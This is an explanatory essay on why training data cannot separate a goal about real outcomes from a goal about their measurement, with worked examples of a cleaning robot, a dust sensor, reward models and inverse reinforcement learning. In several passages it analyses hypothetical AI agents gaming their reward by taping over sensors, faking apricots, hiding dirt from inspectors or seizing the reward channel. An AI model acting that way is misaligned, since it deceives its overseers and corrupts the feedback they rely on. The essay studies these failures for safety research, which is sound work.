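# Why training data cannot tell a goal about outcomes from a goal about their measurements

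## What an outcome goal and a signal goal are

Machine learning systems learn from feedback, which is usually a measurement of what their developers want. The developers of a warehouse robot want parcels in the right bays, but they score the robot on what an overhead camera records. Chatbot developers want correct answers, but they score the chatbot on what a rater thinks of its answers. As long as the measurement is accurate, a system that aims at the outcome and a system that aims at the measurement do the same work and get the same scores. They behave differently only when the measurement is wrong, which may first happen long after training has ended. Writers on AI safety have worked on this problem since at least 2011, under names such as self-delusion, wireheading and environmental goals.

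### The robot and its sensor

The standard example is the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). Its designers have no perfect measure of how clean the office is, so they might base its reward on the messes it sees. The robot can then do well by closing its eyes. A simpler version has one room and one dust sensor. Y is the actual state of the room, clean or dirty, and M is the sensor's reading, "clean" or "dirty".

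The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a robot vacuum cleaner, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest the positions of the dirt and of the objects in its way. Here the state must also cover the condition of the sensor, including any tape over it. An *observation* is whatever information about the state gets through to the robot, or to the process that scores it. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation. At each step the robot receives a number, the *reward*, and the *return* is the total over a whole run:

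R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return.

When no one can write the reward as a rule, developers often train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how a human would rate a piece of behaviour. A *training loss* measures how badly a model fits its data, for example by the average squared gap between the rewards it predicts and the recorded rewards.

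An *outcome goal* is a goal whose value depends on the state of the world. For the robot, let U(s) be 1 if the room is clean in state s and 0 if it is dirty. A *signal goal* is one whose value depends only on the signal. Let V(s) be 1 if the sensor reads "clean" in state s and 0 if it reads "dirty". Then U(s) = f(Y(s)) and V(s) = f(M(s)), with the same f in both. V is also a function of the state, since the reading depends on the dust, the battery and anything covering the lens. But two states with the same reading always get the same V, however different the rooms are.

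Taylor (2016) draws this line between "sensory" and "environmental" goals, and observes that tricking a camera into showing a sandwich is not the same as having a sandwich in the room. Hibbard (2011) formalizes the distinction in *Model-based Utility Functions*. One kind of agent computes value directly from its observations. Another kind first infers a model of its environment from everything it has seen and done, then computes value from the model. Hibbard gives the example of judging his dogs' happiness when they are out of sight, which he does from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen.

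The distinction between an outcome goal and a signal goal becomes unclear if "the signal" means everything the robot has ever sensed and done. Amodei and colleagues note that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, though it is often far too complicated to use. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent on a grid should push diamonds into a goal area but can also paste fake diamonds over its own camera. Rewarding only the exact sequence "one step up, one step right, stop" would prevent the cheating, but it would amount to writing the policy by hand. The definition of a signal goal should therefore specify a particular signal, and the natural choice is the one that the training process uses.

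### Three kinds of signal

That signal can come from different points on the path from the world to the number that drives training. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work, describes an agent that should put one apricot on a plate. A human watches the plate and presses a button when they see an apricot there, and the agent receives the button press as reward. The agent could use a fake apricot to corrupt the human's judgement. It could also seize the button, which would corrupt the recorded reward but leave the human's judgement intact.

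A sensor reading is the simplest kind of signal. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The program that computes the reward works correctly but receives false input. They treat tampering with the program itself as a separate problem.

An evaluator's judgement is also a signal, whether the evaluator is a person or a program (usually called a *grader*). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a robot that triggers a sensor without finishing its task alongside a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality.

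The recorded reward is the last link, the number that the training algorithm reads. It differs from a dust sensor in one way that greatly affects what data can do.

### Why the data give both goals the same score

The *training support* is the set of situations that have a non-zero chance of appearing in training. A *disagreement case* is a situation in which the signal doesn't match the outcome. The robot can face two kinds, a dirty room with a "clean" signal and a clean room with a "dirty" signal. A robot with the signal goal would neglect the dirty room and waste effort on the clean one.

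Suppose now that the training support contains no disagreement case, so that M(s) = Y(s) for every s in it. Then any loss computed from the data gives U and V the same value, however large the sample. The proof is short:

1. Take any s in the training support. Since M(s) = Y(s), it follows that V(s) = f(M(s)) = f(Y(s)) = U(s).
2. Every example in a sample s₁, …, sₙ comes from the training support, so the lists U(s₁), …, U(sₙ) and V(s₁), …, V(sₙ) are identical, number for number.
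3. A loss computed from the data depends on the goal only through that list, together with whatever labels or rewards the data contain. The labels are the same for both goals, so the loss is the same.
4. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 depends on n. The average loss over the whole training distribution is also equal, because situations outside the support have weight zero in it.

The same result holds for returns, because they are sums of rewards, and for losses based on comparisons between two runs. Only a term that depends on more than the values on the examples, such as a penalty on complicated models, can separate U from V. Such a term reflects a bias of the learning method and provides no evidence about the room.

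In Taylor's sandwich example, people train a system to put food in a room. They either place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or press a button whenever there is food. The system then finds an object that weighs the right amount and looks like a sandwich from both the camera's angle and the human's. The training data do not distinguish this strategy from providing real food.

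Arbital's entry describes the same situation with a toy model. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ represents the apricot. During training, a limit on the agent's actions keeps Eₘ₊₁ to Eₙ at zero, and while they are zero the reward equals E₁ exactly. Once the limit is removed after training, some non-zero settings of those variables produce reward with no apricot on the plate, and they do so more easily. The entry calls this an untested proposal, but it shows that the two goals can disagree when variables that stayed constant during training change.

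Theorists often leave out unreachable states, which can further hide where U and V differ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of how much can be inferred about a reward from behaviour, assumes that every state is reachable and removes any that is not. This is harmless if the environment stays fixed. But if no one ever brings tape into the training room, "dirty room, taped sensor" is unreachable there, and removing it removes the whole difference between U and V.

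The obvious remedy is to bring in the tape. One example of a dirty room with a taped sensor and the correct label "dirty" is enough to give U and V different losses. (Statisticians call the general requirement positivity: every combination of the relevant factors must have some chance of appearing in the data.)

This works for the sensor but not for the label. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns what bridge-building is from examples that humans have labelled. The system could conclude that "building a bridge" means building a bridge, or that it means "a situation that humans recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system". The second hypothesis fits the labels at least as well as the first, whatever the examples are. Negative examples do not help, since nobody can label the same example both positive and negative. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced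 Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that must work out its goal from what it observes. If its designers send a large reward to indicate that the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that". The absence of disagreement cases for a dust sensor is therefore a fact about a particular dataset, while for the recorded reward it comes from the way training works, because training can compare a goal only against the record.

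### How closely two goals can agree

The proof assumes the strongest form of agreement, equal values on every example. People often confuse this with two common but weaker forms.

Two goals can assign different values and still have the same best actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true rewards for these rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, and a proxy reward counts the rooms cleaned. A fully clean house is worth 5.5 under the true reward and 3 under the proxy, so a loss that compares values with recorded rewards can distinguish the two. The robot's behaviour may not distinguish them, because if it has time to clean every room, doing so is best under both rewards. If it only has time for either the kitchen or the attic and bedroom together, the kitchen is better under the true reward, by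 3 to 2.5, while the other two rooms are better under the proxy, by 2 to 1. Whether the two goals have the same best actions therefore depends on the options available, which can change with the robot's schedule.

Some ambiguities about value are safe to leave unresolved. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that adding a constant to every return does not change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that when a reward is random, most uses of it need only its average. The ambiguity between U and V is not safe to leave unresolved, because the two lead to different actions in disagreement cases.

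U and V can also agree in all but a small share of cases. Suppose the sensor is wrong in one training example per thousand, and the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. The average losses of U and V then differ by at most 0.001. A sample of 1,000 independent examples has about a 37% chance of containing no example where U and V disagree. With 10,000 examples, that chance is below one in ten thousand. More data therefore helps to tell the two goals apart, which it cannot do when they agree in every case.

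Which goal the rare cases favor depends on where the labels come from. If a careful inspector checked the rooms, the rare cases count against the signal goal. If the labels are the sensor's own readings, the same cases count against the outcome goal, and the better a system fits the data, the closer it comes to V. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models. Where the grader's judgement departs from what the developer intended, training directly discourages the intended action.

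### What can have the goal

So far we have treated U and V only as functions. In practice, the goal belongs to some part of a trained system, and the proof applies slightly differently depending on which part.

A learned reward function is the easiest case because it takes a situation and returns a number. Anyone who can describe a taped sensor to it can see the number it returns. A model that answers questions is nearly as easy. When asked whether the room is clean, it can give the answer that matches Y or the answer that matches M, and the proof still holds with answers in place of values.

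For a policy, which produces only actions, the result needs an extra condition. If no action available in training can lead to a disagreement case, every policy earns the same return under U as under V, so the same policies are best for both. The limit on actions in Arbital's toy model ensures this. But suppose the robot could have taped over its sensor during training and never tried. No example in the data shows a taped sensor, yet a robot that plans ahead with the signal goal might tape over its sensor later, while a robot with the outcome goal would not. Equal scores on past examples therefore do not guarantee equal choices, even inside the training room. Højmark and colleagues state the version that holds for language models, which is that a model pursuing the grader's judgement and a model pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

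This does not mean that training is equally likely to produce either goal. Learning methods have an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, that training can favour a simpler solution over the one the designer wanted, even if the simpler one has a slightly worse loss. The proof does not establish whether "the room is clean" or "the sensor reads clean" is simpler for a given network.

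The result also doesn't imply that a trained system has either goal. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal representation of reward. It is also debatable whether a policy has a goal at all, and philosophers have argued over the same question about animals. Suppose every training room starts dirty and ten minutes of sweeping in a spiral always cleans it. A robot that has learned to sweep in a spiral for ten minutes earns full reward. With tape over its sensor, it would keep sweeping, as a robot with the outcome goal would, but it would also sweep a room that was already spotless.

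## A cleaning robot and its dust sensor: why the data cannot separate the two goals

Suppose the robot's developers collect 100 training examples in the room with one dust sensor. In 60 of them the room is clean and the sensor reads "clean", and in the other 40 the room is dirty and the sensor reads "dirty". Each example has a recorded reward of 1 if the room is clean or 0 if it is dirty. For now it doesn't matter whether an inspector or the sensor supplied these rewards, since both would have given the same reward in all 100 examples.

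| | Sensor reads "clean" (M = 1) | Sensor reads "dirty" (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Room is clean (Y = 1) | 60 | 0 |
| Room is dirty (Y = 0) | 0 | 40 |

The developers then fit the simplest reward model that has room for both goals:

reward = aY + bM

The outcome goal is a = 1, b = 0, and the signal goal is a = 0, b = 1. For the 60 clean rooms the model predicts a + b, and the recorded reward is 1. For the 40 dirty rooms it predicts 0 whatever the weights are, which matches the record. The total squared error is therefore

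60(a + b − 1)² + 40(0 − 0)²

This is zero whenever a + b = 1, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their individual values. Those values matter when the robot meets a situation from one of the empty cells, where the model predicts b alone or a alone.

| a | b | Error on the 100 examples | Predicted reward, dirty room that reads "clean" | Predicted reward, clean room that reads "dirty" |
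|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help separate the two goals. At the best weights, the slope of the error is zero in both a and b, which normally gives two equations for the two unknowns. Here both equations are 60a + 60b = 60. With 10,000 times as many rooms, both become 600,000a + 600,000b = 600,000, which is still only one equation. If the recorded rewards are noisy, more data gives a more precise estimate of a + b but does not constrain a − b.

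A training algorithm still returns one answer. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. In this model the two effects are always equal, so a and b change by the same amount, and if both start at zero, both end at 0.5. If an engineer stores the sensor's output as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, changing the sensor's weight has ten times the effect, and the same run ends with the sensor contributing about 99% of the predicted reward for a clean room. This is a small example of inductive bias, which here favours the signal because of a change in units that has nothing to do with cleaning.

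### Cells empty by chance and cells empty by design

Epidemiologists meet the same table when they try to learn the effect of a treatment from medical records. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, use the example of heart transplants. If doctors always give a transplant to patients in critical condition, the records contain no critical patients who went without one, and hence no information about how such patients would have fared. The condition that rules this out is positivity. For a treatment A and patient characteristics L, it reads

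Pr[A = a | L = l] > 0 for every l with Pr[L = l] ≠ 0

For the robot, L is the state of the room and A is the reading. Positivity then requires that clean and dirty rooms each have some chance of producing either reading. Both conditions appear to fail in the robot's table.

Hernán and Robins point out that the condition applies only to the variables an analysis has to adjust for, so researchers don't need to check that blue-eyed patients had a chance of each treatment. Likewise, the robot's developers don't need data on every combination of wallpaper and dust unless wallpaper could plausibly be part of the goal the robot learned. But doctors usually have a fair idea of which patient characteristics matter, and it is much harder to list everything a neural network might have learned to respond to.

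A cell in the data can be empty by chance or for a structural reason. In their data on 1,566 smokers, Hernán and Robins found four white women aged 66, none of whom had quit. Some women aged 65 and 69 had quit, so the gap at 66 was due to chance in a small sample. They contrast this with a study of a workplace chemical, in which people who are off work cannot be exposed, so the gap would appear in a sample of any size. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) adds treatments that the law forbids to the structural cases, and notes that a structural gap always produces a gap in the sample, but a gap in the sample is not always structural.

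Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, describe the structural gap as a problem of identifiability, because it leaves the answer open even with unlimited data, and the accidental gap as a problem of estimability, because it only makes the answer hard to obtain from the data at hand. They also show that one may not be able to tell from the sample alone which kind of gap it has. Their example table has a group of 15 people who all took the action being studied. In one imagined population, nobody in that group could have declined, and in another, each member had a 1% chance of declining. They call the sample from the second population "unlucky", although with 15 people and a 1% chance, this gap would occur about 86% of the time.

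The robot's 40 dirty rooms are in the same position. If the sensor misreads one dirty room in a hundred, a sample of 40 contains no misread room about 67% of the time. Forty correct readings in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an error rate as high as 7%. If the sample lacks a misread room only by chance, more data would soon include one, but not if the technicians recalibrate the sensor every morning and it never misreads a room.

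A statistical model can sometimes fill an accidental gap in the data. Hernán and Robins estimated the chance that a 66-year-old woman would quit smoking from the rest of the study's participants, by assuming that the chance varies smoothly with age. Zivich and colleagues fill their empty cell by assuming that two patient characteristics act independently of each other. Flexible machine learning still needs such assumptions. In their example of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the result depends on the smallest group a tree is allowed to form. With a minimum of ten people the forest gives a sensible estimate, but with a minimum of five it can put the probability at exactly zero or one, which makes the calculation fail.

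The robot's table is harder to repair than theirs. Their table had one empty cell out of eight, and the neighbouring cells showed what happens when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. The robot's data contain no such comparison. Even under the model aY + bM, which assumes that room and reading act independently, a whole line of values for a and b fits the data. Another standard response to a structural gap is to report a range instead of a single answer. But if the developers know that the reward always lies between 0 and 1, the range for a dirty room that reads "clean" is also 0 to 1, so they learn nothing new. They could also restrict their claims to rooms where the sensor works, as epidemiologists restrict a study to patients who could have received either treatment. That would be honest, but it would not answer the question, which is about rooms where the sensor fails.

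Positivity has the advantage that researchers can sometimes check it by counting the examples in each cell. For the robot, this requires a second source of information about the room. If the sensor's log is the only record of whether a room was clean, every example lands on the diagonal of the table, including rooms that were filthy.

### A sensor that is almost always right

Most real sensors make mistakes, so the off-diagonal cells usually contain a few examples. If the recorded rewards were exact, a single misread room with the correct reward would be enough to determine a and b. When the rewards are noisy, how well the data determine a and b depends heavily on the number of misread rooms.

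Suppose an inspector scores 10,000 rooms, half of them clean, and the scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5. Let ρ be the correlation between the state of the room and the reading. Correlation inflates the variance of the estimated weight a by a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²)

compared with a sensor whose readings have no relation to the room. The table assumes that the sensor errs equally often in clean and dirty rooms and that the fit includes a constant term.

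| Correlation ρ | Misread rooms out of 10,000 | Variance inflation | Standard error of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 500 | about 5 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 50 | about 50 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 5 | about 500 | 0.22 |

A sensor with a correlation of 0.999 is wrong once in 2,000 rooms, which most engineers would consider excellent, but the developers then need about 500 times as many rooms to learn the weight with the same precision. A more accurate sensor makes it harder to find out whether the robot's reward depends on the sensor. As ρ approaches 1, the number of rooms needed grows without limit, and at ρ = 1 the two cells are empty again.

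### Correlated features in preference data

Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Developers often train a reward model on comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The responses can differ in many features, such as truthfulness, length and tone, and these features tend to be correlated. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the causal-inference conditions to this setting. Almost every response is unique, so positivity would fail if applied to the texts themselves. They therefore assume that a limited set of underlying features determines the reward, and require only "latent positivity", which means that every combination of those features, across the prompt and both responses, has some chance of appearing. If this holds, along with standard assumptions about who rates what, a reward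 model can in principle predict preferences between texts that no one has rated.

To see how much near-violations matter, they used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and labeled the response with the higher reward in each pair as better. They trained the reward models on only the texts and these labels. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, with correlations between the two features ranging from 0 to 0.9. They then tested each model on new comparisons of the same kind, and on comparisons where one response was more truthful but the other followed instructions better.

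| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same kind of comparison | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy on familiar comparisons fell by less than two points, while accuracy on the conflicting ones fell by almost seven, towards the 50% that guessing would achieve. The middle column alone therefore shows little of the effect. The gap between the columns was already about five points at zero correlation, probably because the conflicting comparisons are closer calls. A response that is better in one respect and worse in the other tends to have a similar total reward. Only the growth of the gap reflects the correlation. In the full UltraFeedback collection the correlation between the two features is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get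 without any special selection.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain the decline with a simplified model in which feature differences follow a normal distribution. When one response is better on both features, any positive weights pick the right winner, so the comparison reveals little about how to weigh them. Only conflicting comparisons do that, and their share of the data is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

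This share is 50% at a correlation of 0 and about 14% at 0.9. At 0.9, only about a seventh of the data determines the weights, so a few odd examples can shift them.

A second experiment covers the case with no overlap. It uses a public dataset in which some raters judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups also saw different prompts, since the harmlessness raters worked on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt, and trained three models on 30,000 comparisons at each setting. One of the three had an additional training objective meant to remove the link between prompt type and rater. When rater objective and prompt type always matched in training, all three models scored between 64% and 69% on matching test cases and below 55% on mismatched ones. The additional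 training objective helped when the data contained some mismatched cases, but it did not make up for having none. With 10% mismatched cases, the model trained with it scored 58.9% on the mismatched test, against 55.9% for the plainest model. With none, it scored 53.5%, slightly below the plainest model's 54.9%. This experiment is only an analogy to the robot's two goals, because the variables that coincide are a rater's objective and a type of prompt.

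The paper gives two caveats. First, perfect correlation is unrealistic in practice. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the first experiment does not strictly violate positivity, and with unlimited data the model could recover the right weights. Second, its conditions are sufficient for identifying the reward but not necessary, since data from several different environments may identify it under weaker conditions. The robot illustrates the second caveat. Positivity requires examples in both empty cells, but if the reward has the form aY + bM, filling one cell is enough, because it determines one weight and the sum of the weights then determines the other.

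The first caveat is convincing for features such as truthfulness and length, which vary for many independent reasons. It is less reassuring when the way people collect the data produces the correlation. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied this problem in small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a good predictor of success, though the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. These recordings contain no examples of still water on the wrong square because competent agents don't stop early, and thousands more competent recordings wouldn't add any. One variant produces some examples by adding obstacles that appear at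 random and can halt the agent on its way.

Chen and colleagues also tried to choose more informative recordings for people to rank. In the version with a strip of lava to avoid, their method raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 over five runs, mostly because fewer runs settled on the wrong feature. They describe the statistical evidence for an improvement as not particularly strong. Their method can only select from recordings that already exist, so it can find an agent that stopped in the wrong square only if some agent did.

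### Who labels the missing case

Now suppose the developers fill one of the robot's empty cells. A technician tapes over the sensor so that it reads "clean", leaves the room dirty, and adds the example to the other 100. The model predicts b for this room, and what b must be depends on the source of the recorded reward.

| Added example | Model predicts | If an inspector reports the true state | If the sensor supplies the reward |
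|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty room, reads "clean" | b | 0, so b = 0 and a = 1 | 1, so b = 1 and a = 0 |
| Clean room, reads "dirty" | a | 1, so a = 1 and b = 0 | 0, so a = 0 and b = 1 |

One example is enough to select either goal, depending on how it is scored. If a developer hears that the training data lack variety and adds hundreds of examples with taped sensors, but keeps the automatic scoring, the data will favor the goal about the sensor's reading over the goal about the floor.

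Suppose the sensor reads "clean" in ten dirty rooms. The inspector scores nine of them, and the automatic score stands for the tenth. The least-squares fit then gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. In general, the weight on the sensor equals the share of these misread rooms that the sensor scored. The 60 rooms where the inspector and the sensor agree don't affect this weight, no matter how many more of them are added.

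A correct label in one cell settles the matter only because the model is so simple. If the developers add a term for the combination of room and reading, so that

reward = aY + bM + dYM

then the taped sensor and the inspector's report still give b = 0, but the data now require only a + d = 1. One solution is a = 0, d = 1, which rewards the robot only when the room is clean and the sensor reads "clean" as well. A robot with that goal would do nothing to fool the sensor in a dirty room, since it gains nothing by it. It might go on scrubbing a spotless room whose sensor is stuck on "dirty", or tamper with the sensor there. Only an example from the other empty cell rules this out. A large neural network has room for many more such combinations, including "whatever the sensor reads, unless there is visible tape on it".

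The inspector and the sensor are symmetrical in the table, but not once the inspector's report becomes the recorded reward. Developers can collect data that count against the dust-sensor goal by scoring with something better than the dust sensor. If the scorer is poor enough, they can also collect data that count against the outcome goal, even by accident. But no data can count against the goal of satisfying the scorer, because the scorer's report is the label, just as in the bridge-building case.

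In the UltraFeedback experiment, for example, every verdict followed the two features exactly, so each conflicting comparison pulled the model towards the intended weights. But the truthfulness feature is itself a score assigned by an AI grader, so a reward model that learned the weights perfectly would have learned to predict that grader's truthfulness scores.

Better scoring still helps, because it changes the cases in which the two goals disagree. If an inspector looks into the room, the robot can no longer earn reward by taping over its sensor, but it can still do so by hiding dirt under the rug. If the inspector also lifts the rug, that stops working too. Each improvement requires someone to think of the next trick, such as hiding dirt under the rug, and inspectors who don't make systematic mistakes.

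## Reward functions recovered from behaviour and comparisons

When nobody can put a number on how clean a room is, developers can watch a person who cleans well and infer a reward that would explain the person's behaviour. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, they thought an inferred reward might help to model how animals and people learn, and that engineers could use it to train an agent. Ng and Russell also thought that a reward often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of actions does. For example, "clean rooms are good" is shorter than a record of every stroke of the mop, and it still applies in a building with a different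 floor plan.

Ng and Russell recognised that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. They proposed choosing the reward under which the demonstrator beats every alternative by a margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it does not separate a reward for a clean floor from a reward for a sensor reading that the floor is clean. In a room where nobody can tamper with the sensor, cleaning beats idling by the same margin under both rewards.

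To work backwards from actions, a learner needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always takes a best action. A more forgiving one, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that better actions are merely more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the demonstrator's expected return after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The demonstrator makes mistakes less often when β is larger.

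For raters who compare two runs, the usual model has the same form, with G(ξ) for the return of run ξ:

P(rater prefers ξ₂ to ξ₁) = exp(βG(ξ₂)) / (exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂)))

### When an ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, works out how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward. It treats a data source as a function f from rewards to data. For comparisons, f(R) is the full set of choice probabilities. For demonstrations, it is the demonstrator's policy. Unlimited data determines f(R*) exactly, where R* is the true reward, but the learner may still settle on any reward R for which f(R) = f(R*).

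The *invariance partition* of f puts two rewards R₁ and R₂ in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can distinguish between rewards in the same group, because the data have the same distribution under each of them.

An application of the reward is also a function, g. For example, g(R) might be the set of best policies in a particular building. Its partition groups together the rewards that are interchangeable for that purpose, and so describes how much ambiguity the application *tolerates*. The data are good enough for the application if every group of f lies inside a single group of g:

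f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⇒ g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂

Any reward function that fits the data will do if all the functions that fit it give the same results in use. Otherwise, at least two reward functions fit the same data but give different results.

### Shaping, redistribution and masks

Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward that leave the data as they were. The best-known change is *potential shaping*. It gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adjusts the reward for each step:

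R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose a robot can go straight into a dirty room or fetch a mop first, with γ = 0.9, and that Φ is 10 while the robot stands outside with the mop and 0 otherwise. The robot now gains 9 points for fetching the mop and loses 10 on entering the room. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. In general, the return of every run that starts in state s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of those runs stays the same. This would also be true in a different building.

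Shaping depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, the later loss would count as only 8, and fetching the mop would earn a spurious point. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar detour to show that even a small change in γ can reverse the choice of route, because Φ can be arbitrarily large.

*Redistribution over successor states* moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. The same paper gives the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward might give 3 points for landing straight to the right and nothing for the diagonals, while another gives −3 for straight right and 3 for each diagonal. Trying to move right earns 1 point on average under both, so an agent on the slippery grid behaves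 identically. On a dry grid, where the agent always goes straight, moving right earns 3 points under the first reward and loses 3 under the second, so the agent's behaviour can differ.

A *mask* lets the reward take any value on a chosen set of transitions (each a state, an action and the next state). The masks that matter here cover transitions the agent cannot reach, which are the cells left empty by design in the robot's table. If the training building has no stairs, a reward of a million points for rolling down a staircase fits the data exactly as well as a penalty of a million.

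### What comparisons reveal

Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues covers raters who follow the model above and compare complete runs from the possible starting states. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ give the same choice probabilities for every pair of such runs if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every reachable transition,

where Φ has the same value k in all starting states. On unreachable transitions R₂ can be anything. In words, comparisons determine the reward up to shaping of this restricted kind and a mask of unreachable transitions.

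The proof starts by turning the choice probabilities back into returns. If raters prefer ξ₂ to ξ₁ with probability p, then

G(ξ₂) − G(ξ₁) = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p))

Comparing every run with one reference run gives all the returns up to a shared constant, which shaping accounts for. Φ must be equal across starting states because unequal values would change raters' comparisons of runs that begin in different rooms.

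Raters who make mistakes are more informative than perfect ones, because their error rate shows how much better one run is than another, not only which is better. This depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form. Richer data can also remove the ambiguity caused by shaping. If raters compare fragments of runs, down to a single step against no step at all, the learner can recover the exact reward of every possible transition. The rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined.

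### The robot with and without tape

Put the robot in a dirty room with one move to make. Success is worth 1 under either goal, as before, but cleaning now takes effort worth 0.2. Cleaning therefore yields 0.8 under both goals, and idling yields 0. The training building contains no tape, so the robot cannot cover the sensor. With β = 1, both goals predict that a rater will prefer a cleaning run to an idling run with probability

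e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0) ≈ 0.69

Unlimited comparisons would establish this figure precisely, and ln(0.69/0.31) would give back the 0.8. They would say nothing about which goal produced it.

The robot then moves to a building where tape is lying around and covering the sensor takes effort worth only 0.05.

| Option | Value under the outcome goal | Value under the signal goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.8 |
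| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the sensor | −0.05 | 0.95 |

A robot that always takes the best option cleans under the outcome goal and covers the sensor under the signal goal. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 covers the sensor about 23% of the time under the outcome goal and about 44% of the time under the signal goal.

The two goals differ by a mask, since they disagree only about a transition that the training building rules out. The difference can't be shaping, because shaping changes the return of every run from the same starting state by the same amount, whereas replacing the outcome goal with the signal goal changes the return of the cleaning and idling runs by 0 and that of the covering run by 1. The comparisons therefore pass the test for finding the best policy in the training building, but fail it for finding the best policy in the building with tape.

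Adding a second source of data from the same building does not help, because it has the same mask. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out something the other allows. But they find that most sources have similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, so they recommend using data from several environments. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different dynamics (those with linearly independent transition matrices) guarantee transfer even when the reward stays partly ambiguous. For the robot, though, at least one of the environments has to include tape.

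Economists, who study the same inference problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, often resolve the ambiguity by adding a normalization. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses one to pick a single reward from each class of observationally equivalent rewards. This is harmless for shaping, since all the candidates rank policies the same way, but with a mask the arbitrary choice decides what the robot does with the tape. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two ambiguities, showing that behaviour in a fixed environment identifies a reward only up to shaping and up to changes on events that have zero probability under the demonstrator's policy.

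### Impossible, or possible and never done

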